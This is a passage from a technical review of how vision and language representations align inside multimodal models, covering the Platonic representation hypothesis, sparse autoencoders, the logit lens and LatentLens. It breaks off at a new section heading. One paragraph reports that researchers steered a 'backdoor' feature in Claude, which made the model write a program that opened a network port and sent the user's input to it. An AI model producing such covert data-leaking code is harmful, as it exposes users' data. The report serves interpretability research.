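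In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a broader version of Merullo and colleagues' idea. Under this hypothesis, networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks become more capable, whatever data they learned from. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) gives a concrete form of the hypothesis for pictures and text, in which a language model encodes two captions similarly if a vision model encodes the matching pictures similarly.

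The main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes the procedure. Take $n$ pictures with captions, and for each pair $i$ find the $k$ pictures nearest to its picture in the vision model, $N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$, and the $k$ captions nearest to its caption in the language model, $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The score is the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

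Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and $k = 10$. If two of the ten nearest neighbours of a horse photograph are also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption, that pair contributes 0.2. Two unrelated models would average about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The score rose with the quality of the language model, which Huh and colleagues took as a sign of convergence.

*Back into Plato's Cave* reports that this trend weakens greatly in a set of a million pairs. A likely reason is that the larger set requires finer distinctions. Among 1,024 pictures, the neighbours of a horse picture may show other large animals, and both models can agree on those. Among a million, they may show horses in the same pose or light, which captions rarely mention.

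*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that some measures of similarity give high scores even to unrelated data when the vectors have many dimensions and there are few samples, and that larger models have longer vectors. The study corrected for this across 204 pairs of models by comparing each score with scores for randomly matched inputs. After the correction, the models still agreed on nearest neighbours, but CKA no longer rose with model size. CKA is a common measure of overall geometry that compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in the other. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which things are close to each other.

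You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances, in effect a tree of the shortest links needed to connect all the samples. After correction, models converged on this measure too, and the trend flattened only as the measures depended more on exact distances. So on their account, models fail to converge on distances at any scale.

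Their global measure may partly reflect local structure, because the tree it uses always links each sample to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that these links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. It also finds that the corrected CKA trend does not vanish with the data prepared as in Huh and colleagues' original work, and it treats global convergence as an open question.

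These measures provide only indirect evidence about the linear map. A linear map can stretch a space and change which points are neighbours, so it can relate two spaces that share few neighbours. Two spaces can also share every neighbour even though one is bent relative to the other in a way that no linear map can undo. The measures all compare positions, so they can't show whether a model uses the structure that the spaces share.

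*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests more directly how models use their features. At a chosen layer, it gives each word a vector, which is the change to the hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word at that position or later. For an image classifier, it does the same for each class. The word vectors of vision and language models mostly match after a rotation fitted on a subset of the words. This is much stricter than allowing any linear map, because a rotation preserves every length and angle. If "horse" and "donkey" are 26 degrees apart in one model, they have to be about 26 degrees apart in the other.

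The study then took a word's vector from a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to the visual tokens of a vision-language model. This changed the object that the model reported in the image, but only in the region where the vector was added. A direction learned entirely from text can therefore affect a different model at image positions. This result comes closer to the same-effect claim than anything in the GPT-J study. The study is weaker evidence about vision without language, because the vision-language model had also learned from text, and image classifiers learn from named classes, which makes them more like NF-ResNet-50 than BEIT.

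The rotation result does not necessarily contradict You and colleagues' finding that distances agree poorly. You and colleagues compare the activations that pictures and captions produce, while the rotation relates directions that change a model's output. A photograph and its caption can lie at quite different distances from their neighbours even if the later layers of both models respond to similarly arranged directions.

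## Where in a language model image patches begin to resemble words

When a frozen language model receives a picture, the visual tokens pass through the same layers as words do. Two studies of frozen models disagree about where image patches begin to resemble words. In one, patches match text features only from about layer 18 of 26, while in the other, most patches already resemble words before the first layer has processed them. The studies compared the patches with different things, which explains much but not all of the disagreement.

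### Text-trained dictionaries applied to pictures

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP's image encoder to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. As in LiMBeR, they trained only a linear adapter, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 instruction-and-answer examples. On GQA, a test of questions about photographs, the resulting system gave the exact answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images.

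Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on text already existed for every layer of Gemma-2-2B. Because the language model stayed frozen, Venhoff and colleagues could use these SAEs as a record of the features it had learned from text. They applied each layer's SAE to the 256 visual tokens at that layer and took three measurements.

The first measure is the SAE's squared reconstruction error, averaged over the visual tokens. The second measure, which they call sparsity, is the average share of the dictionary's latents that a visual token activates. If a token activates 160 of 16,000 latents, the share is 1%. An SAE usually reconstructs unfamiliar vectors badly and uses too many latents for them, so both measures should fall towards their values for text as the visual tokens become more like text.

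For the third measurement, which tests meaning, Venhoff and colleagues discarded latents that fired on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text used to describe the latents. They then took the three strongest remaining latents in each image and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. For comparison, they gave Gemma the same information in words and repeated the measurements.

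All three measures converged around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that the visual tokens are fully mapped onto language features there but misaligned with them in earlier layers.

The first two measures depend on a vector's length as well as its direction. If an SAE misses a tenth of every vector's length, a vector ten times as long has a hundred times the squared error. A longer vector also pushes more latents over their thresholds. In the three-latent dictionary from the first section, the word "horse" activated only the horse latent. If its vector were ten times as long, its dot product with the snow direction would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the snow latent would fire too. Visual tokens are often very long, so some of the apparent misalignment in early layers may only reflect their length. The third measure is less affected because it ranks latents instead of counting them.

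Late convergence also does not occur in every model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports it in Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the visual tokens never came to match the patterns that the SAEs show for text.

In a work-in-progress post on the Alignment Forum, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues took text-trained SAEs from the original Gemma-2B and applied them to a LLaVA model built on Gemma-2B. They used pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each class, they listed the latents shared by the most pictures, after removing latents that appeared too often across the whole set. The table gives the top latent's description and how many of the class's 100 pictures shared it.

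| Class | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | underwater animals and marine research (88) | oceanic fauna (77) |
| Skyscraper | real estate listings and office spaces (11) | physical structures or buildings (68) | buildings and structures (87) |
| Cloud | possessive pronouns (4) | aerial activities (62) | divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

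The second latent for clouds at layer 12 is labeled "cloud computing and infrastructure", and 89 of the 100 cloud pictures activated it. Cloud computing is related to clouds in the sky only by name, so either the latent is tied to the word "cloud" in all its senses, or the automatic label describes only part of what the latent responds to.

This evidence is informal. LLaVA's language model had changed during fine-tuning, and the post shows only a few classes. Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the latents, and it recognised the 100 classes almost as well as the vision encoder did. As with any probe, this shows that the latents still contain information about the class, but not that they kept the meanings they had for text.

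### What the logit lens finds

With the logit lens, words also appear mainly in the later layers. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B with 170 photographs that each contained a large object. They measured the share of the object's patches whose top word was the name of its class. This share averaged 23.7% in the best layer for each image, which was on average layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model of a different design, the share was only 6.5%, at layer 25.1 of 29. In a LLaVA example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the patches of a plate produce "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on.

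The 23.7% figure is hard to interpret because it counts only exact class names. Some patches of a patterned sweater produced "diam" and "cross", apparently for its diamonds and crosses, and these good descriptions would count as misses. But choosing the best layer separately for each image raises the average.

The layer numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the logit lens can return noise for a concept that a middle layer represents in a different format from the final layer.

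### LatentLens

Krojer and colleagues designed LatentLens to avoid this problem by comparing visual tokens with words as the model represents them in the middle of processing a sentence. It has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of phrases through the language model and store the vector of each word at several layers.
2. Run an image through the full system and take the vector of one visual token at the layer of interest.
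3. Compute the cosine similarity between this vector and every stored vector, including those from other layers.
4. Return the words with the five most similar vectors, along with the phrases they came from.

In symbols, the best match for the visual token $h_i$ at layer $m$ is

$$\arg\max_{j,\,t,\,\ell}\; \cos\!\big(h_i^{(m)},\, r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$ is the stored vector of word $t$ in phrase $j$ at layer $\ell$. The search covers $\ell$ as well, so a visual token at layer 1 can match a word at layer 16. For a patch of a church tower, one match was the word "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower with clocks.

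The phrases were 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people described individual regions. Krojer and colleagues stored at most 20 vectors per vocabulary item at each of eight layers, including layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24.

The researchers tested nine systems they built by pairing each of three frozen language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They also tested six vision-language models released by other developers. For each layer of each system, GPT-5 looked at 100 patches and judged whether at least one of the five words for each patch fitted. A word could fit by naming something visible in the patch, describing a related idea, or naming something elsewhere in the image.

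Averaged over all 15 systems and all layers tested, GPT-5 judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable using words from LatentLens, 32% using words from the nearest input embeddings, and 24% using words from the logit lens. The logit lens did much better in the deeper layers of some systems. In the OLMo systems, its share rose from less than 25% in early layers to between 60 and 80% at layers 24 and 30. With LatentLens, the share was between 60 and 85% at nearly every layer of the nine trained systems.

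The share of patches that could be interpreted by comparing them with input embeddings varied widely between language models. From the input layer on, it was 34 to 62% in the OLMo systems but less than 20% in the Qwen2 systems. The similar test that found GPT-J's visual inputs unreadable may therefore have depended as much on GPT-J's embedding table as on the inputs.

DINOv2 learned from images without any text, but its patches were about as interpretable as those of the other encoders. With LLaMA3, an average of 77% of patches were interpretable for DINOv2 and 62% for SigLIP, even though the DINOv2 system wrote much worse captions. So an encoder does not need to learn from language for its patches to resemble words. But the adapter did learn from captions, and this seems to be essential. When Krojer and colleagues trained an adapter only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom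 of the picture, the share of interpretable tokens in the OLMo and CLIP system fell from 72% to 38%.

Replacing the three-layer adapter with a linear one barely changed that system's score, so the simpler adapter that Venhoff and colleagues used is unlikely to explain why they found no early match.

Results for the released models varied much more:

| Model | Average share of visual tokens judged interpretable |
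|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

Size alone cannot explain the low scores in the last row, because Molmo-72B is larger than either of those models. Krojer and colleagues do not determine the cause.

### The Mid-Layer Leap

LatentLens searches several layers, so it also shows which layer's words a visual token resembles most. Visual tokens at the input mostly match words from the middle of the network, typically layers 8 to 16, although one might expect them to match words from the earliest layers. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap.

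In the system that combines OLMo with SigLIP, most of the nearest words for visual tokens at the input come from layer 8. By layer 8, the visual tokens match words from their own layer. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest words come from layer 16 whatever the depth of the visual token. In all six released models, visual tokens at the input also match words from a later layer, although in Qwen2-VL-7B it is only layer 4.

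The early layers of a language model use context to determine what a word means. The input embedding of "bank" is the same in a phrase about rivers as in one about money, and the vectors differ only after attention has added information from the surrounding words. A vision encoder does something similar for an image before the language model receives it, so each patch's vector already reflects the patches around it. Krojer and colleagues therefore suggest that patch vectors enter the language model resembling word vectors from several layers in.

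A constant match with layer 16 could also occur if the vectors stored from that layer pointed in directions close to many others, which would make them the nearest neighbours of almost anything. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few unusually large dimensions dominated the similarities and found no systematic sign of it. A comparison with vectors unrelated to any image would be a more complete control.

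### How much the judge and the phrases contribute

The figure of 68% depends on GPT-5's idea of a fitting word. On 1,020 cases that the researchers also labelled themselves, GPT-5 agreed with the human majority 84.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, here about 0.51. This is good agreement, but it only shows that GPT-5 applied the standard much as the researchers did. The standard itself is generous. One fitting word out of five is enough, and the word may refer to a different part of the picture.

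The adapter trained on "top" and "bottom" scored 38% even though its interpretable tokens mostly matched the same few general words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", which shows that the measure is lenient. The two larger models scored no higher, at 33 to 35%, so their scores are weak evidence that their visual tokens resemble specific words. An adapter trained for only 100 steps scored 12%, which is probably closer to what chance matches would give.

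The choice of phrases may also favour LatentLens. Its stored words all come from descriptions of photographs, while the other two methods use the model's whole vocabulary, which includes word fragments and code. Limiting all three methods to the same words would show how much of the difference comes from context. The phrases can't account for the whole result, though, since the barely trained adapter used the same ones.

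Retraining the adapter with a different random seed left the score almost unchanged, but on average only half of a patch's five nearest words stayed the same. The new words were closely related in meaning to the ones they replaced. A patch therefore does not have one fixed translation into a word, even with the same encoder and language model.

### Text moves more than pictures do

Much of the apparent conflict with the SAE results disappears if text representations change direction in the early layers and image representations mostly do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "horse" points along (1, 0) at layer 1 and along (0, 1) at layer 8, while a patch of a horse stays at (0.2, 0.98). The cosine between them rises from 0.2 to 0.98, so a comparison within each layer would show the patch becoming more like text, even though only the text moved. A search across layers would match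 the patch at layer 1 to the word at layer 8.

Measurements from the nine trained systems fit this account. By layer 4, the cosine similarity between a text token and its own input vector is often below 0.4, while for visual tokens it often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, found the same difference in frozen language models given images, video and sound.

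Visual tokens may change so little because their vectors are so long. In Krojer and colleagues' systems, they are often ten to a hundred times as long as those of text tokens. Each layer rescales its input before processing it, so it adds a vector of roughly similar size to either kind of token. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to the token's current vector. For a text token of length 1, the cosine between the old and new vectors is $1/\sqrt{1 + 9} = 0.32$. For a visual token of length 100, it is $100/\sqrt{10{,}000 + 9}$, or more than 0.999.

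Each SAE that Venhoff and colleagues used had learned only the text features of its own layer. The SAE for layer 1 would have no latent for a direction that text begins to use at layer 8, so it would not match a visual token along that direction to any text feature. Patches would therefore appear to converge with text only in later layers, even if they had resembled words from the start.

The depths don't match exactly, however. The Mid-Layer Leap usually goes to a layer between a quarter and just over half of the way through the network, while the SAE measures converge at about 70%. Differences in length between visual and text vectors could account for part of the delay, because reconstruction error depends on length, while cosine similarity doesn't. They could also help explain why LLaMA-3.1 never converged by the SAE measures. In LLaMA3, a close relative, Krojer and colleagues found visual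 tokens with lengths above 100,000, but LatentLens could still interpret most of the visual tokens. One could test both explanations by shortening the input's visual tokens to the length of text vectors and applying SAEs from the middle layers to them.

The similarity between visual and text tokens depends even on where within a layer one measures it. Shukor and Cord found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in the residual stream of Vicuna-7B, the language model in their main experiments. Inside the layers, it reached about 0.45 and was highest just after attention. They conclude that the two kinds of token occupy separate narrow cones of the space, but that each layer moves the cones slightly closer together.

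They also report that different inputs use largely the same weights. For each task, they scored each weight by its size and the strength of the activations it receives, then kept the highest-scoring weights. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of weights kept for both divided by the number kept for either. The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of questions about images, 0.67 between image questions and sound captions, and 0.65 between image questions and text captions.

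Some of this overlap is expected by chance. Two random selections that each keep a fraction $p$ of the weights have an expected overlap of $p/(2 - p)$, which is 0.33 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.54 when $p$ is 0.7, the two fractions in the study. The score also depends on the size of each weight, which is the same for every input, so some further overlap is built in. The small difference between 0.69 and 0.65 is more informative, because it shows that changing the modality reduced the overlap only slightly more than changing the set of image questions did. But the same weights can process unrelated features, so this is not evidence that any particular concept has the same direction in both modalities.

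### Making a picture from a word's vector

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) found a match in early layers by going from words to images. They took a word's vector from a layer of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until the image's vector at the same layer pointed in the same direction. If another model can recognise the resulting image, the word's vector must have contained some information about what the thing looks like.

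The word's vector is its activation minus the average for 100 other words. The image's vector is a weighted average of its patches, each minus the average patch of a plain grey image. These subtractions remove much of the general difference between images and text. To discourage pixel patterns that fool only one model, the researchers built the image from both coarse and fine components and added random shifts and noise at each step.

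One study tested more than 100 concepts at seven of a language model's 34 layers and asked GPT-5 what each image showed, giving it the category as a hint. At layer 1, GPT-5 identified more than 50% of animals, about 70% of seasons, 50% of activities and 30% of celebrations. It identified almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Some images contained the written word for the concept instead of a picture of it. Neurons in CLIP similarly respond to both words and pictures.

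The hints make guessing much easier. A random guess among the four seasons, for example, is right a quarter of the time. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable, so they are the best evidence for an early match. Failures at other concepts are weak evidence against one, because the optimisation may not have found a good image.

This experiment compares words and images within a single layer and still finds a match at layer 1, so a same-layer comparison can detect early alignment, at least after subtracting each modality's average. However, Gemma 3's language model was trained on images as well as text, so its early layers may have adapted to images in a way that a frozen model's cannot.

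Recognition also collapsed at layers 15 and 20, close to where alignment improves according to other methods. In a simpler test with photographs of apples and oranges, the word "apple" was more similar to apples than to oranges in the early and late layers, but around layers 15 to 22 both "apple" and "orange" were more similar to random noise than to either fruit. InternVL 3 8B, which the researchers tested only on animals in the main experiment, had no such collapse. They suspect that their similarity measure is poorly suited to Gemma's middle layers.

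### Whether the model uses the early match

Krojer and colleagues did not test whether changing an interpretable visual token changes the model's answer. A patch could resemble "horse" at the input without any later layer using that resemblance.

Neo and colleagues' interventions suggest that LLaVA uses an object's patches in fairly late layers. Replacing those patches and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens, with an average visual token made LLaVA fail 87% of the questions it had answered correctly, while replacing 40 random tokens had no effect. They also blocked attention from the object's region to the position that produces the answer. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 left accuracy unchanged, but blocking it in layers 15 to 24 lowered accuracy to 82% of its original level. Blocking it in all layers lowered accuracy only to 67%, so the answer must also depend on information that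 reaches that position by other routes, such as through the words of the question.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, tested more directly whether pictures need the early layers. They found that about 40% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-type models carry almost no information specific to the image and can be removed without loss. The lengths of the remaining tokens are closer to those of text tokens in the middle layers than to those of input embeddings. Inserting the visual tokens directly into a middle layer preserved performance, and on some tasks the shallow layers hurt it. This agrees well with the Mid-Layer Leap and, unlike it, comes from an intervention. It shows that the early layers are unnecessary for pictures, but not that the later layers process a horse patch as they would the word "horse".

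Kravets and colleagues came closer to testing that. They added the SAEs' reconstruction error to the adapter's training loss, which pushed the visual tokens towards combinations of text features. The tokens then matched the SAEs from the first layers, even in LLaMA-3.1, and the strongest latents fitted the image about three times as often. They could remove an object from the model's description by subtracting a text latent's direction at selected patches, and replace it by adding another direction, for example changing a running dog into a running cat. These edits worked 35% better for removal and 47% better for replacement than the best methods that steer the vision encoder.

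The encoder affected how precisely such edits could target an object. With Gemma-2-2B, the visual token that most strongly activated an object's latent lay within the object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2, but only 20% of the time for CLIP. Editing the patches that show the cat may therefore miss much of what a CLIP-based system represents about it.

The edits are good evidence that directions learned from text can control a frozen language model's output about a picture. They are weaker evidence about ordinary adapters, because Kravets and colleagues had trained theirs to produce vectors that text features can reconstruct.

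## Features learned from text that respond to pictures and drawings

Some features a dictionary learned from text also respond to pictures, even though no one trained an adapter to match the two. The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only on the model's activations for text, yet the latent also fired on photographs of the bridge. This is good evidence of a shared direction for one concept, but it does not show how many other concepts have one. Later studies of open models counted shared features, and their figures range from less than 1% to 77%, largely because they define sharing differently.

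### A text dictionary tested on photographs

In the largest of the three dictionaries, the bridge latent's strongest activations on text are essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Some latents fire strongly on many pictures, whatever the content, so to find those that respond to a photograph of the bridge, the researchers removed any that also fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift. The bridge latent was the strongest of those left. The next two respond in text to places in San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers, and the fourth responds to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails. The dictionary has about 12 million live latents, so four such closely related ones are unlikely to rank highest by chance.

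Training fitted the bridge latent to text alone, which makes the result more meaningful because it rules out two problems. An SAE trained on pictures as well as text can merge an image direction with a text direction or split a shared concept in two, as happens with CLIP. A photograph can activate this latent only if the photograph's vector has a substantial component along the direction that detects the bridge in text. Vector length alone probably doesn't explain the activation. Visual tokens are often long, and a very long vector could have large components along many directions at once, but the photograph of Taylor Swift presumably produced long vectors too and did not activate the bridge latent.

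A dictionary learned from text can reveal features that text and pictures share, but not features that the model uses only for pictures. Templeton and colleagues also report no reconstruction error for images, so it is unclear how much of a photograph's vector the text latents capture.

The experiment also does not show that a feature learned from text transferred to a new modality. Pictures were new to the SAE, but Claude 3 Sonnet already accepted them. The model may have come to use the same direction for text about the bridge and pictures of it while learning from both kinds of data. The frozen GPT-J is clearer evidence of transfer because its weights were not trained on pictures.

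### Backdoors and hidden cameras

A more abstract example is a latent that responds to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also fires on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (tools that secretly record what someone types), and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. A related latent for insecure code fires on pictures of people getting past security measures. Visual resemblance can't explain the link, because hidden cameras look nothing like code.

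The backdoor latent affects what Claude writes. When the researchers steered Claude by fixing the latent at a high value, it wrote a program with a backdoor that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it, using variable names like "socket_backdoor". However, the steering examples all use text prompts, and the study didn't remove the latent while Claude was describing a hidden camera, so the claim that the latent has the same effect with pictures remains untested. Strong activation alone is a poor guide to a latent's importance. In one text example, only three of the ten most active latents were also among the ten whose removal changed the answer most.

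### What the strongest examples leave out

The latent's name may also be too narrow. "Backdoor" fits the text that activates it most, but a hidden camera is not a backdoor in the usual sense. "A concealed device or way in" would fit both, though a broader description also makes it easier to find a match between words and pictures. The keylogger advertisements probably also contain writing, which Claude may have read, much as CLIP reads a label on an object.

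A label based on a latent's strongest examples can mislead. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 text activations of each of four latents matched the latent's label. The match was good for the strongest activations and got worse as they weakened. At lower strengths, the bridge latent also fires for similar bridges and other tourist attractions, and a latent for transport infrastructure fires on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The researchers had chosen the four latents for their straightforward meanings, and the ratings cover only text. They found it harder to measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present.

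The researchers consider very weak activations unimportant because the largest ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the labels for text, but it doesn't address how the picture examples were selected. The researchers picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and they don't report how many latents respond to the same thing in text and in pictures. With 12 million live latents, even very rare accidental matches would supply plenty of examples to choose from. This objection doesn't apply to the bridge latent, which ranked first among all the latents left after filtering when the model was shown a photograph of the bridge. But striking examples would be easy to find whether a model shared most of its concepts between modalities or very few.

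Measuring how often features learned from text also respond to pictures would require sampling latents at random, describing each from its responses to text alone, and testing the descriptions on new photographs.

### Eyes drawn with characters

In *Circuits Updates* (October 2025), Anthropic researchers looked for shared features in two kinds of drawings made of text. ASCII art arranges ordinary characters into a picture, for example with two @ signs for eyes. SVG code describes a picture as a list of shapes, such as a circle with a given centre, radius and colour. The researchers had Claude generate smiling faces in both formats and removed all comments and labels. They then examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an SAE trained on one of its middle layers.

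In one study, a latent for "eye" fired on prose about eyes in several languages, on the @ signs in an ASCII face, and on the small circles that form the eyes of an SVG face. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and more capable model, latents for eyes, mouths and noses fired both on an ASCII face and on the corresponding parts of an SVG dog. The study's introduction describes such results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

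These drawings enter the model as text tokens, through the same vocabulary and input embeddings as prose, without a vision encoder or an adapter. The study therefore shows sharing within one modality. The work on CLIP's Spider-Man neuron involved the reverse case, in which the written word entered as pixels. Still, a line of code for a black circle has little in common with a sentence about eyes, so the latent must respond to something more abstract than the characters.

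The "eye" latent depends heavily on what comes before the eye. An @ sign alone does not activate it. In the ASCII drawing, the top two lines of the head are enough: an underscore, the slashes that form the forehead, and the two @ signs. In SVG, a single circle for the face is enough. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the latent no longer activated, even though the drawing still had a complete yellow face further down.

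The order matters because when the code for an eye comes before the code for the face, the model cannot yet use the face to interpret the eye. Each shape in an SVG has its own coordinates, so moving a line of code may barely change the finished picture. The latent therefore reflects what the model can infer about a shape from the code up to that point, which may differ from what a viewer would see in the finished drawing.

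Further tests with the dog fit this account. When the researchers moved one of the eye circles to the top of the code, it activated the eye latent less, while the other eye and the pupils still activated it. The ears and nose also activated it to some extent, perhaps because they could have been eyes. A mouth latent fired most on the left jowl. After the researchers moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the same latent fired most on the dog's red collar, a rounded rectangle that came next in the code. In a second dog, drawn by a person, the nose circle came before the eyes and activated no nose latents. It activated nose latents once the researchers moved it to a position after the eyes in the code.

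The researchers do not know whether the latent fired on the collar because the collar is shaped like a mouth or because it was near the eyes in the code, which is a weakness of the method. If position explains most of the firing, the latent may represent an expectation that a mouth comes next more than recognition of a mouth's shape. However, with the code in its original order, the latent fired slightly at the start of the tail's code but stopped once the coordinates began, which suggests that shape matters.

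### Features that perceive and features that produce

Anthropic's researchers distinguish perceptual features, which respond to a concept in the input, from motor features, which make the model more likely to produce it. A perceptual feature for smiles fires on a smile. The motor feature "say smile" fires on tokens that usually come just before the word "smile", and its main direct effect is to raise the scores of words for smiling. It remained unclear whether unit 2019 in GPT-J was perceptual or motor.

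The two kinds of latent fire in different places in the drawings. In the ASCII face, the mouth latent fires on the mouth, and the "say smile" latent fires just before it.

The researchers tested whether such features also control drawing by giving Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asking for another in a similar style. Without steering, the model copied the face with a slightly lower smile. When they steered negatively with the "say smile" feature, it drew a frowning face, or a straight mouth at an intermediate strength. The same feature turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Steering positively with "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and "say wrinkles" added wrinkles.

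The change from smile to frown can be very small in the code. In the original face, the mouth is a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60), pulled towards a third point at (50, 80). The vertical coordinate in SVG increases downwards, so the curve sags in the middle and forms a smile. Moving the third point to (50, 60) would make the mouth straight, and moving it to (50, 40) would make it a frown. The code does not have to contain the word "smile", so lowering that word's score could not produce the frown by itself. The later layers must therefore use the direction to choose the shape of the curve.

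The researchers had found these features from activations on plain sentences about smiles, eyes and cats. A direction identified in prose changed a drawing in the expected way, which supports the claim that a feature has the same effect across two very different uses of text. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison against random directions of the same size and a count of the features that failed to have the expected effect. Motor features steered drawings better than perceptual ones in these experiments, so a feature can respond to a smile in every format and still be of little use for producing one. The researchers did not investigate how either kind of feature becomes active, so prose and SVG could activate the same feature through different circuits.

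### How many features respond to both

Open vision-language models allow more systematic counts. In Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, the model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and each SAE learns from image patches and captions together. Each has 114,688 latents, of which at most 256 are active at a time. The researchers labelled the latents automatically:

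1. For each latent, they collected ten images and ten captions that activated it strongly, and hid the patches and words on which it did not fire.
2. A vision-language model described what was visible in each image, and a language model described the highlighted words in each caption.
3. The language model summarised each set of descriptions in a short phrase, or reported that they had nothing in common.
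4. If a latent had both an image phrase and a text phrase, the language model scored their similarity from 0 to 1.

They did this for an ordinary SAE and for a new kind, the structured SAE. The structured SAE groups the patches of each image into 20 regions, based on the model's attention and on distance. It adds two penalties, one of which discourages a latent from firing in several regions. If latent $j$ has strength $s_j^g$ in region $g$, its contribution to that penalty is proportional to

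$$\Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2.$$

One latent that fires with strength 1 in three regions adds $3^2 = 9$ to the penalty, while three latents that each fire with strength 1 in one region add 3 in total. The penalty therefore favours more specialised latents.

Between 97 and 99% of the latents received at least one phrase, and the table's percentages are out of those latents. The last column is the share with two phrases multiplied by the fraction of those pairs that scored above 0.

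| SAE and layer | Phrase for both | Images only | Text only | Both, with related phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, layer 5 | 77.2 | 17.8 | 5.0 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary, layer 10 | 77.0 | 18.5 | 4.5 | 25.2 |
| Ordinary, layer 15 | 68.1 | 27.2 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, layer 20 | 65.6 | 27.2 | 7.2 | 20.2 |
| Structured, layer 5 | 72.1 | 26.3 | 1.6 | 24.3 |
| Structured, layer 10 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 1.6 | 17.6 |
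| Structured, layer 15 | 40.4 | 58.1 | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| Structured, layer 20 | 54.9 | 42.3 | 2.8 | 17.5 |

Liao and colleagues call every latent in the first column multimodal because it has an understandable pattern in each modality, but the two patterns may be unrelated. One latent responds to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire" in captions. Another responds to pictures of city skylines with writing and to text describing Pomeranian dogs. The figures in the last column are closer to a rate of shared concepts, and they are about a third as large as those in the first.

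Even that column is lenient, because any score above 0 counts as related. The instructions tell the language model to score "chihuahua" and "malamute" at about 0.5, and "dog" and "dog tongue" at about 0.7. Some pairs are clearly about the same thing, such as one latent's phrases "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" for images and "Big Ben" for text. A comparison with randomly paired phrases would show how often phrases score above 0 by chance.

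The method could also miss matches. By the study's measure, the examples behind the image phrases were much less similar to each other than those behind the text phrases. A vague image phrase may fail to match a precise text phrase even if the latent has one clear meaning.

Among latents with both phrases, the structured SAE raised the share with related phrases by one to four percentage points. Liao and colleagues take this as better agreement between modalities. But fewer latents had both phrases, so the share of all labelled latents with related phrases fell in three of the four layers. At layer 15 it fell from 21.9% to 14.1%. The vision-language model and its activations were the same in both cases, so these differences come entirely from the dictionary. Fewer latents may have had both phrases because the penalty split some general latents into several that each respond to a particular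 visual detail with no matching word in the captions.

### Why another count is so much lower

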